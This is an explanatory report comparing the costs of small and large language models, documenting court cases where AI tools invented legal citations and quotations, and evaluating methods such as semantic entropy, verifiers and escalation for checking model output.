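The saving also depends on how each model divides text into tokens. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, found that the same long prompt takes about 1.25 times as many tokens on Haiku 5.5 as on Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic estimates 1.3. That alone reduces the saving over Haiku 4.5 from 90% to about 87%. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Haiku 5.5 is here*, puts the saving at nearly 75%. If that is right, a typical job takes about two and a half times as many tokens as it did on Haiku 4.5, perhaps because users can't turn off the new model's reasoning.

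Long documents change the price comparison between developers, because Haiku 5.5's price rises fivefold above 100,000 tokens, while GPT-6 Luna keeps its lowest price up to 272,000. Reading a 150,000-token file costs 7.5 cents with Haiku and 1.5 cents with Luna.

The reasoning setting can make an even larger difference to cost. Willison asked Haiku 5.5 to draw a pelican riding a bicycle at several settings. At the lowest setting, the drawing used about 1,900 tokens, cost 0.09 cents and took seven seconds. At the highest, it cost 3.4 cents, 36 times as much, and took more than five minutes. A 1,900-token answer would cost 1.9 cents at Sonnet's prices, so a brief answer from Sonnet can be cheaper than a long one from Haiku.

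Humanity's First Exam found something similar. Haiku 5.5 at its highest setting averaged 13,351 reasoning tokens per question, which cost about 0.67 cents at list price. Opus 5.5 at its low setting used 252, which cost about 0.50 cents even though its price per token is 40 times as high. Opus got 61% of the families right every time, compared with 42% for Haiku. These reasoning costs exclude the question and the written answer, which cost far more with Opus, so Haiku would still be cheaper for jobs with a lot of text to read.

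A Stanford-led study by Chen, Zaharia, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared what reasoning models cost to run. In 21.8% of comparisons between two models, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. Buyers therefore need to measure costs on their own tasks, at the reasoning setting they intend to use.

Developers' claims about cost need the same care. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5.5 costs up to 30% less per task than its predecessor because it needs fewer tokens. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) quotes Artificial Analysis as finding that Sonnet 5.5, at its highest setting, generated more tokens per task than any other model it had tested. Both can be true, since the two comparisons probably used different tasks and settings. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026) reports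 that Opus 5.5 has a list price 20% lower than Opus 5's and a typical cost about 40% lower, which implies that it uses about a quarter fewer tokens for the same work.

### Cost per correct result

Cost per correct result is a more useful figure than cost per job because it accounts for jobs that produce wrong results. It is the total spent on a set of jobs divided by the number of correct results.

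Princeton University's leaderboard for AI agents publishes the data needed to calculate the cost per correct result. *Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025)* lists a total cost of $2.66 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific programming tasks. The model solved 19 of them, which comes to 14 cents per correct result. *Claude Haiku 4.5 High (October 2025)* lists a run with more reasoning, which cost $3.41 and solved 24 tasks, again at 14 cents each.

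On SciCode, another test of scientific programming, Haiku 4.5 cost $232 and solved none of the problems. On all five benchmarks where it ran without extra reasoning, some other model offered a better combination of accuracy and cost. Haiku 5.5 has since replaced it at a tenth of the list price, so these results do not show that the newer model is a poor bargain too.

For professional work, the calculation should also include the time people spend checking. Suppose a firm wants summaries of 1,000 contracts. Each contract has 10,000 tokens and each summary has 1,000, including any reasoning. Haiku 5.5 costs 0.15 cents per contract and Sonnet 5.5 costs 3 cents. Suppose also that 90% of Haiku's summaries and 95% of Sonnet's are correct (these accuracy figures are invented), and that an employee who costs $60 an hour spends two minutes checking each summary.

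| Cost per correct summary | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Without checking | $0.0017 | $0.032 |
| With two minutes of checking, discarding wrong summaries | $2.22 | $2.14 |
| With two minutes of checking and ten minutes to repair each wrong summary | $3.00 | $2.53 |

Haiku is about 19 times cheaper than Sonnet if nobody checks the summaries. When an employee does check them, wages make up nearly the whole cost, and Sonnet is slightly cheaper because the employee spends less time on summaries that turn out to be useless. The two models break even at about half a minute of checking per summary if the firm discards the wrong ones, and Sonnet's advantage grows if someone has to repair them.

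When software can check the output, as it can with the names of code packages, the small model keeps most of its price advantage. The firm could also send only the doubtful contracts to the larger model, an approach that a later section discusses.

A firm that doesn't check the summaries has to weigh the price difference against the harm from errors. For 1,000 contracts, Haiku costs $1.50 and leaves 100 wrong summaries, while Sonnet costs $30 and leaves 50. With Sonnet, the firm would pay an extra $28.50 to avoid 50 errors, or 57 cents per error. A wrong contract summary could easily cost more than that, but a wrongly sorted email might not.

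## Invented citations in court filings, and why people do not check

Errors in court filings are much better documented than errors in unchecked contract summaries, which the public seldom hears about. Opposing lawyers and judges look up the cases that a brief cites, and judges often describe the false ones in published decisions.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023 the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT to look for precedents because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six cases that did not exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. Judge Kevin Castel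 fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

Charlotin lists a few slightly earlier incidents, including one in Australia. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a ruling by the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court, Elrod (2026) calls *Mata* the first high-profile incident in the US federal courts.

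### United States v. Farris

More recent cases often involve false statements about real precedents. John Farris pleaded guilty to federal charges in Kentucky and received a longer recommended sentence for his leading role in drug trafficking. His publicly funded lawyer, Steven Howe, appealed the increase. The file name of Howe's main brief, "CoCounsel Skill Results", made the judges suspicious. CoCounsel is the AI assistant of Westlaw, a major legal research service.

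In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit found three invented quotations in the brief. The brief attributed one to the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines and the other two to earlier decisions of the same court. All three sources exist, but none contains the quoted words, and the judges could not find similar wording anywhere else.

The brief also misstated what the two decisions held. It claimed that the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court did cancel an increase, but for a technical reason irrelevant to Farris's appeal. The invented quotation from *Anthony* said there was no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, although that defendant had admitted to being a director and supervisor.

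Howe told the court that a member of his staff had uploaded documents to CoCounsel, which wrote the first draft. He worked on the draft for six hours but did not properly check its quotations or its account of the cases. He prepared the reply brief the same way, and it repeated two of the false quotations. He said he was unfamiliar with the program and had no disciplinary record in his 40-year career.

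The court refused to pay Howe for his work on the appeal and removed him from the case. It also sent its opinion to the Kentucky Bar Association, and to its chief judge to consider disciplinary proceedings. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

Confirming that the cited cases existed would not have exposed any of these errors. Models with web search often made the same kind of error on HalluHard.

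### The duty to check

A lawyer's duty to verify a filing does not depend on which model helped write it. The Sixth Circuit held that lawyers must check both their citations and the statements they attribute to the cited sources, whatever tools they use. It also faulted Howe for leaving staff to supervise the AI's work.

The Fifth Circuit had considered requiring filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its text, but decided that existing rules were enough. In *Fletcher*, it fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. She first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI until the court asked about it directly.

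Proposals in some states would make lawyers' duty to check citations more explicit. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a proposal by the State Bar of California to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A Texas proposal would treat a signature on a filing as a statement that its citations, quotations and accounts of past rulings are not fabricated.

### What the database counts

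Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on false material from generative AI, usually fake citations. He leaves out mere accusations, with a few exceptions. The database listed 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 by November 23. About 1,390 of those date from 2026.

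In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analyzed the database's 1,492 US entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' cases led to a professional sanction, and many of the others ended in a warning. When a court ordered a lawyer to pay, the median amount was $3,000, including any contribution to the other side's legal fees.

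These totals do not show how often AI makes errors in legal work, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. The number of cases could rise even if models became more accurate, because more people used them.

### Which model wrote the filing

Court decisions rarely identify the AI tool. Vaquill found a named tool in 117 (20%) of the 587 US cases involving lawyers. About 57 of these named ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 14 named Claude. Roughly 30 to 40 involved a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT's lead may only reflect its popularity.

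Even when a tool is named, the model's size or tier is rarely clear. Of 50 decisions that Charlotin lists from November 4 to 17, 2025, three name ChatGPT and one names Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results. None of the entries gives a model version. "ChatGPT" could mean a free model or the most expensive one, so the cases cannot show that small models are to blame.

Information about the filers doesn't settle the question either. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. About 90% of the law firms had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half had only one. Such firms may be more likely to use free or cheap tools, but they also have fewer people to check a brief. Similarly, people who represent themselves often depend on free tools, but many also lack both legal training and access to commercial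 databases.

A controlled experiment by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), *Who Checks the Citations?*, gives a better idea of what free users receive. They sent 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, each of which had been the default in free ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025, and looked up more than 8,000 citations in legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference number. They did not check whether the models had described real cases correctly, so the true error rates are higher.

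GPT-3.5 hallucinated about 25% of its citations by this definition. The best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, hallucinated 1.23%, but the later GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57%, so a newer default model is not always more reliable for this task. The experiment does not compare free models with paid ones, or models of known size, so it cannot isolate the effect of size.

### Research tools built for lawyers

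Legal research companies sell products that search a database of real cases before they answer. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested three: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites their 2025 article for hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such systems. These rates are the share of answers that contained a hallucination, so they are not comparable with Liu and colleagues' figure, which is a share of citations.

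The study is too old to show how often current products make mistakes. For example, Westlaw's owner launched a new version of CoCounsel in August 2025. But the *Farris* briefs came from CoCounsel, so specialized tools still made such errors after the study. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions another case, from October 2026, in which someone admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

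Marketing may have led some lawyers to trust these tools too much. *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that Charlotin compared vendors' claims about hallucinations at different times and concluded that most vendors had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly. Lawyers who paid for a specialized product because its maker promised real citations had a reason not to check them, but courts do not accept that reason.

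### Why people do not check

Lawyers who file false citations often have to explain themselves to a judge. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* found that the lawyers most often blamed their assistants. Others cited computer problems, family emergencies, their own carelessness or pressure to take on more cases. Liu and colleagues also found lawyers who said they had lacked the time to check. The lawyers giving these explanations hoped for a lighter penalty, so their accounts are weak evidence of what happened.

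The lawyers' actions are more informative. Howe spent six hours on the CoCounsel draft, so he was evidently willing to put in some work. But a lawyer can read a brief closely and tighten its argument without opening the cases it cites.

False quotations are particularly easy to miss in this kind of reading. One in Howe's brief was "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient". It sounds like something a judge would write, supports the argument and comes with the page number of a real case, so nothing in it would prompt a reader to look it up. Elrod writes that hallucinations in court filings are now often false quotations, and that these are harder to recognize than nonexistent cases.

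Even people looking for errors miss many of them, as the human checkers did in the 2024 study of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM model families.

Seeing a model fail does not always make people more careful. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

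People without lawyers may not realize that they need to check citations. Liu and colleagues cite court decisions observing that these litigants often do not know AI can invent cases. If a case is missing from free databases, they may also be unable to tell whether it is obscure or invented.

### Whether users know which model answered

Users could check an answer more carefully if they knew it came from a small model, but many do not choose the model. OpenAI replaced the default model in the free version of ChatGPT during Liu and colleagues' study period. For someone who used that version throughout, the share of false citations would have fallen to about a twentieth of its original level, then risen about fivefold, without any decision by the user.

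Some products also switch models within a conversation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a router that sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and smaller "mini" versions that take over when a user reaches a usage limit. A lawyer could therefore start researching a brief with one model and finish with another. Anthropic notifies users when it switches them from Fable to Opus, which at least gives them a chance to adjust.

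In other products, the model is even less visible. A person who reads Google's AI Overview has only typed a search. The *Farris* opinion names CoCounsel but not the language model behind it, and Howe may not have known which one it was. Readers can tell little about the model from the answer, because a small model can write a convincing quotation in the same legal style as a large one.

### Whether better models make unchecked errors more dangerous

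Some people worry that users of a model that is usually right will grow careless and miss a larger share of its rare errors, while others argue that fewer errors mean less harm. A rough calculation with Liu and colleagues' figures shows when each side would be right.

Suppose a model writes briefs with 20 citations each, and errors are independent. A lawyer looks up three at random and files the brief if all three are real. Otherwise, the lawyer checks the rest and fixes any that are false.

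| Model | False citations | Briefs with at least one, before the check | Briefs filed with at least one | False citations filed per 100 briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 99.7% | 42% | 179 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 74% | 56% | 91 |
| Best GPT-4o release | 1.23% | 22% | 18% | 20 |

With GPT-3.5, the check usually finds a false citation and the lawyer fixes the brief. GPT-5.1 makes far fewer errors, but the check finds one only 18% of the time, so the lawyer files more briefs with at least one false citation. The total number of false citations still falls by about half. Since a single invented case can lead to a sanction, the lawyer could be worse off with the more accurate GPT-5.1. With the best GPT-4o release, errors are rare enough that the number of briefs with a false citation and the total number of false citations both fall well below those for GPT-3.5.

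This lawyer is equally careful with every model, but the same small check becomes less informative as errors become rarer. A more accurate model always helps a lawyer who checks nothing. Properly checking every citation keeps false ones out of filings with any model, but it takes just as long with a more accurate one.

If people check less as models improve, some of the benefit disappears. A lawyer who catches 74% of GPT-3.5's false citations and none of GPT-5.1's would file about the same number with either. A lawyer who switched from GPT-3.5 to the best GPT-4o release and then caught none would still file fewer false citations, unless they had been catching at least 95% of them before.

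The court cases suggest that many people were not checking much to begin with. The lawyers in *Mata* failed to check citations in 2023, when ChatGPT's default model invented about a quarter of them, so years of accurate answers can't have made them complacent. The Louisiana lawyer trusted Claude just after it had made mistakes. If people like these never checked much, better models won't reduce their checking by much, and a lower error rate should mean less harm.

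However, newer models may give users more to check. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document, which raises the chance that at least one is false. The newer models also cite lesser-known cases. Later sources had cited the typical case chosen by GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for a GPT-4o model. A lawyer is more likely to notice when a landmark case is misdescribed than when a minor one is.

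Recent court data seem to support the more optimistic view. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November, when Robert reported the figures. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and does not think there are many cases, all things considered. He has developed his own citation checker, so he has no obvious commercial reason to play the problem down.

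The decline may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin adds some cases long after the decision. The database had 1,455 entries on May 17, but later quarterly counts suggest that about 1,630 of its cases date from before then, so more than a tenth were missing at the time. If the third quarter's count is similarly incomplete, most of the drop from 435 to 376 would disappear, though probably not the whole decline since the start of the year.

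Fewer recorded cases could also mean that courts are missing more errors. Judges and opposing lawyers can detect an invented case by looking it up, but they have to read a real case to discover that a brief misrepresents it. If models now invent fewer cases and misdescribe more real ones, the database could gain fewer entries each quarter even if the number of misleading briefs stayed the same.

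## How to check the output of a cheaper model

Checking every claim is the surest way to keep false statements out of finished work, but it is slow. Suppose a law firm has a small model read its clients' leases and draft 1,000 factual claims, such as "The warehouse lease ends on 30 June 2028". An employee who spends two minutes on each claim needs more than 33 hours to check them all.

Software can do part of the checking, so that the employee spends most of their time on doubtful claims. Each automatic check misses certain kinds of error. Some checks cost far more to run than others, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest.

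### Permission to leave a blank

The firm can prevent some errors by adding a line to the prompt such as "If the lease does not give the answer, write 'not found'". Without that line, a model may make up a plausible date, as every model in Roig's document tests did at least occasionally.

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested an instruction of this kind on three older OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Each model received 50 questions. Ten had an answer in the supplied text. On the other 40, the model should have abstained, for example because the text lacked the answer or because two sources contradicted each other. Without the instruction, the models gave answers they should have withheld on 30–50% of the 50 questions. With the instruction, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o gave no such answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's share fell from 50% to 6%.

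The cheaper GPT-4o mini did as well as GPT-4o, so a small model can follow the instruction. GPT-3.5 Turbo was less dependable. When Hintsanen asked 100 questions without supplying any text, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 38 despite the instruction, while the other two models answered none.

GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o each needlessly declined one of the ten questions they could have answered. At that rate, about 100 of the firm's 1,000 claims would come back blank, and the employee would have to fill them in. But one refusal in ten questions is very weak evidence, since the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The test also favored cautious models, because abstaining was right four times out of five, whereas most questions about a lease have an answer in the lease.

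The instruction may help less with questions that a model answers from memory. Every model tested on AA-Omniscience receives a similar instruction, yet GPT-5 still gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer on about 80% of the questions it did not get right.

### Quotations that a program can find

The firm can also require the model to support each claim with a word-for-word quotation and the name of the document it comes from. A short program searches the document for the quotation, ignoring differences in spacing and line breaks, and rejects the claim if it finds no match. This check costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time.

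Such a program would have caught all three invented quotations in the *Farris* brief if it had the text of the sources to search. It would not have caught the brief's false account of how the court ruled in *Washington*, because a match shows only that the quoted words appear in the source. For example, a model could correctly quote a clause that lets the tenant end the lease early, then claim that the clause gives this right to the landlord.

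Contradictory documents cause a similar problem. Hintsanen also tested a program that scored how well each answer was supported and blocked those that scored too low. The score combined the share of the answer's words that appeared in the supplied text with two measures of how stable the answer was. When two sources disagreed, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o tended to pick one and stick to it, and the program let 70% of those answers through. A lease and its later amendment can easily give different end dates, and a quotation from either would match the supplied text.

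Matching numbers is harder than matching quotations. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested a commercial checker on 29,320 claims. One of its rules, which compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source, caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. Such a rule can reject a rounded figure or a correct total that the source never states, so it is better to have a person review a mismatched claim than to delete it.

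Some true claims have no matching quotation. A lease without a break clause is unlikely to contain a sentence stating that it has none, and the total rent across 12 leases appears in none of them. These claims have to go straight to another check.

### Asking the same question ten times

When a model makes up an answer, it often gives a different one if asked the same question again. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this inconsistency to detect errors without knowing the right answer. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives G12D.

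The simplest version of their method needs only the model's written answers, so it works with commercial models:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, at a temperature above zero so that the answers can vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model or a smaller specialized program can judge. "30 June 2028" and "the last day of June 2028" would go into one group.
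3. Calculate the share *p* of answers in each group, then the semantic entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*.
4. Flag the claim if *H* exceeds a chosen threshold.

If all ten answers agree, *H* is 0. If seven give 2028, two give 2027 and one gives 2029, *H* is 0.80. If all ten differ, *H* is 2.30, its maximum.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one had the higher score 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Model size made little difference. But the models answered from memory, so the figure may not hold for claims drawn from leases.

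The grouping step can also cause false alarms. In one test, some answers gave a launch date as "1998" and others as "1 October 1998". The program treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

Checking a paragraph with several facts takes extra steps, because a second version may differ only in which facts it mentions. Farquhar and colleagues had a model split the text into single claims and, for each claim, write questions that it would answer. They then collected three new answers to each question and compared them with the original claim.

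Asking a small model the same question repeatedly is affordable. If each lease has 10,000 tokens and the model rereads it for every answer, 10,000 answers require 100 million input tokens. That costs $10 at Haiku 5.5's list price and $200 at Sonnet 5.5's, not including the cost of writing and grouping the answers.

### Errors that a model repeats

If the model gives the same wrong date ten times, the entropy is zero and the claim passes the check. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for answers that vary by chance and state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

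*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy on errors that a model repeats consistently. It counted an error as consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the first. Semantic entropy ranked these errors above correct answers 36–54% of the time, which is no better than guessing. It ranked errors that varied above correct answers 82–92% of the time.

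According to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), the small model Llama 3 8B gave identical answers in all ten runs for only about 12% of its hallucinations. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many that repeated. Asking the same question several times and comparing the answers should therefore expose a larger share of a small model's errors than of a large one's, as the results of Humanity's First Exam also suggested.

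Agreement among repeated answers is still a poor guarantee that they are correct, even with a small model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed results from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who collected 50 answers from OpenAI models to each of many hard science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% across all the questions, so strong agreement was hardly informative. For the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano, the most common answer was wrong 50% of the time when agreement was that strong and 60% of the time overall. These questions had only four possible answers and were much harder than finding a date in a lease, so the firm should expect lower error rates, but it cannot assume that a stable answer is correct.

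Errors are also harder to detect when one follows another. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined long answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a series, and the later ones were nearly four times as common. As on HalluHard, models build on their earlier errors, which makes the next words more predictable. The firm can probably avoid some of this by requesting each claim separately instead of asking for one long memo.

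### Checking each claim with a verifier

A verifier is a program or second model that checks whether a source supports a claim. It receives a passage and one claim, and returns a verdict, often with a probability. *MiniCheck* (2024) showed that a model with 770 million parameters could do this as accurately as GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the cost. Its developers had GPT-4 write realistic claims containing errors, then trained the small model to recognize the errors.

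The same researchers created the standard benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, which now combines 11 sets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* explains that the benchmark tests whether a document supports a claim. A verifier will therefore pass a false claim if the document contains the same mistake.

Verifiers are ranked by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject. Guessing scores 50%. Scores have risen slowly. A later MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters scores 77.4%, and *ThinknCheck* (2026) reached 78.1% with 1 billion. In mid-November 2026, the best score on the public leaderboard was about 79.5%, and GauntletScore matched it.

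A verifier with a good average score can still fail in a specialized field. On a separate set of scientific claims, ThinknCheck scored 64.7% and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. The firm should test a verifier on leases before relying on it.

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 claims are false, and that a verifier catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It flags 40 false claims and 95 true ones. The employee can check these 135 claims in four and a half hours, but the 865 unflagged claims still include 10 false ones.

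Real verifiers do somewhat worse. The table applies the average rates that Hobbs and Hinson report to the same 1,000 claims. GauntletScore sends each claim to two cheap models. Unless both confidently accept the claim, it also goes to a more expensive model. The last row shows the results for one of the cheap models on its own.

| Verifier | Claims flagged | False claims caught | False claims left |
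|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 135 | 40 | 10 of 865 |
| GauntletScore | 211 | 39 | 11 of 789 |
| One of its cheap models alone | 137 | 33 | 17 of 863 |

GauntletScore's developers wrote the study and own the company that sells the product, but they have published its verdict on every claim so others can check the score.

Results also depend on the type of text. Some of the benchmark's claims are summaries several sentences long that are mostly right but have one wrong detail. GauntletScore caught 58% of the unsupported summaries, and the cheap model caught 37%. In about half the cases where only GauntletScore was right, it had found the error by reading the summary one sentence at a time. The firm should likewise split a draft into single claims before sending it to a verifier.

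When a draft contains fewer errors, a larger share of the flags are false alarms. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims are false, the hypothetical verifier catches eight of them but still flags 99 true ones. The employee then finds about one error in every 13 flagged claims, and may start approving them without checking them properly.

### Asking a second model

A firm could have two models judge every claim and accept only those that both approve. How much this helps depends on how often they make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that both accept:

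share = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4%, or 2 of the firm's 50. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept 8.8%, or between 4 and 5. With a correlation of 1, both accept the same 10, so the second model catches no false claims that the first missed.

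Two models can make many of the same errors even when they come from different companies. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a cheap verifier that returns a verdict and a probability but no text, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Of the 198 unsupported claims, Jev accepted 46 and Astra 28. If their errors had been independent, both models would have accepted about 6 or 7 of the same claims, but both accepted 24. Jev therefore caught only four of the 28 claims that Astra missed. At that rate, adding Jev to Astra would catch about one more of the firm's 50 false claims.

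*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models. The researchers also used each developer's most accurate model to grade others. It overrated weaker models, particularly those from the same developer, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A developer's flagship model may therefore not be the best checker for that developer's small model, even if it is convenient.

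Choosing an unrelated model as the checker helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly. The models' accuracy mattered more than whether they were related. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern among 15 small models making rough numerical estimates. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, and those from the same family were not measurably more alike than others.

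A majority vote among several models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so they could outvote those that were right.

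Some evidence is more encouraging. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5 14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. Li also found that models from different developers seldom gave the same wrong answer about rare facts.

The format of the questions may explain much of this difference. Tan and colleagues asked open questions, as did Li, and these have many possible wrong answers. A multiple-choice question has only a few and a yes-or-no verdict has one, so two models that are both wrong can easily give the same answer. The firm will probably learn more if the second model finds the lease's end date itself and a program compares the two dates than if the second model judges whether the first one's answer is right.

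When a yes-or-no question is unavoidable, the firm can also ask about the opposite claim. A model that accepts both "the lease ends before 2028" and "the lease ends in 2028 or later" must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues found that this check detected 30–78% of the errors that two models shared, depending on the dataset, after they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes. The check can't detect an error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

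### When to escalate

Escalation means keeping the small model's answer when its confidence score is above a threshold and sending the rest to a larger model or a person. The score can be a verifier's probability or the agreement among repeated answers. If the small model costs *s* per claim, the larger one costs *b*, and a firm escalates a share *e* of the claims, the expected cost per claim is *s* + *eb*.

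Do Rosario and Atef tested this with the same two models by sending Astra the claims Jev was least confident about. The table applies their results to the firm's 50 false claims.

| Method | Model cost per 1,000 claims | False claims accepted, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | $0.05 | 12 |
| Jev, with about 30% of claims sent to Astra | $2.92 | 10 |
| Astra alone | $8.93 | 7 |

Escalation cut the cost of using Astra by two-thirds, but it let more false claims through. Jev's confidence did not help much in choosing which claims to send to Astra. Picking 31% of the claims at random cost $2.81 and gave an overall accuracy indistinguishable from Astra's in this test. A larger sample might have shown some benefit. Astra was right on 34 claims that Jev got wrong, but wrong on 41 that Jev got right.

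Escalating between models saves only $6 on a job of 1,000 claims, so the firm might as well send every claim to the more careful verifier. The saving matters to a company that checks millions of claims.

The employee's time costs much more than either model. Astra rejected 27% of the supported claims in the test and Jev rejected 18%. On the lease job, Astra would flag about 296 claims and Jev about 211. At $60 an hour, checking the extra 85 claims costs about $170 and finds four or five more false ones, which is roughly $37 per false claim. That is worthwhile if a wrong date in a lease costs the client hundreds of dollars, but not if someone will catch the error the next day at no cost.

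Having a person check a claim is worthwhile when *q* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *q* is the probability that the claim is false, *L* is the loss from missing the error and *c* is the cost of the check. If a two-minute check costs $2 and a missed error would cost $20, an employee should check claims with more than a 10% chance of being false. If a missed error would cost $200, the threshold is 1%.

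About 1.2% of the claims that the hypothetical verifier passed are false. If a missed error costs more than about $170, the employee should check all 865 passed claims too, so the verifier saves no work. It may still catch errors that the employee misses.

The firm has to estimate the probabilities from its own documents, because a model's stated confidence can be badly wrong. Jev's stated confidence was 100% on ten claims that it got wrong. The firm should also choose the threshold on one set of claims and test it on another. When Do Rosario and Atef used the same claims for both, balanced accuracy came out 1.7 points too high and the cost appeared to be $1.62 instead of $2.92.

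### What a person should check

How much checking a model's output needs depends on how much harm an error could do and how easily someone would notice it. If a model sends an email to the wrong department, the recipient will usually notice and forward it. An invented software package could do serious harm, but a registry lookup can quickly detect it. In both cases, the firm can use a cheap model without having a person check every item.

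The dangerous errors are harmful ones that look right, such as a wrong drug dose or a false account of a court ruling. A qualified person should check every statement of this kind against its source, whichever model wrote it. Courts may require such checks. Hobbs and Hinson report that in September 2026 the Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, proposed requiring a person to verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI.

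A person also has to check for omissions, because all the automatic checks start from something the model wrote. This means reading at least some of the leases in full and comparing them with the summaries.

### Auditing a random sample

After the checks, the firm still needs to know how many errors remain. The employee can estimate this by checking a random sample of the claims that passed, ideally without seeing the verifier's scores. Checking only flagged claims or the first few pages of the draft would not give a reliable estimate.

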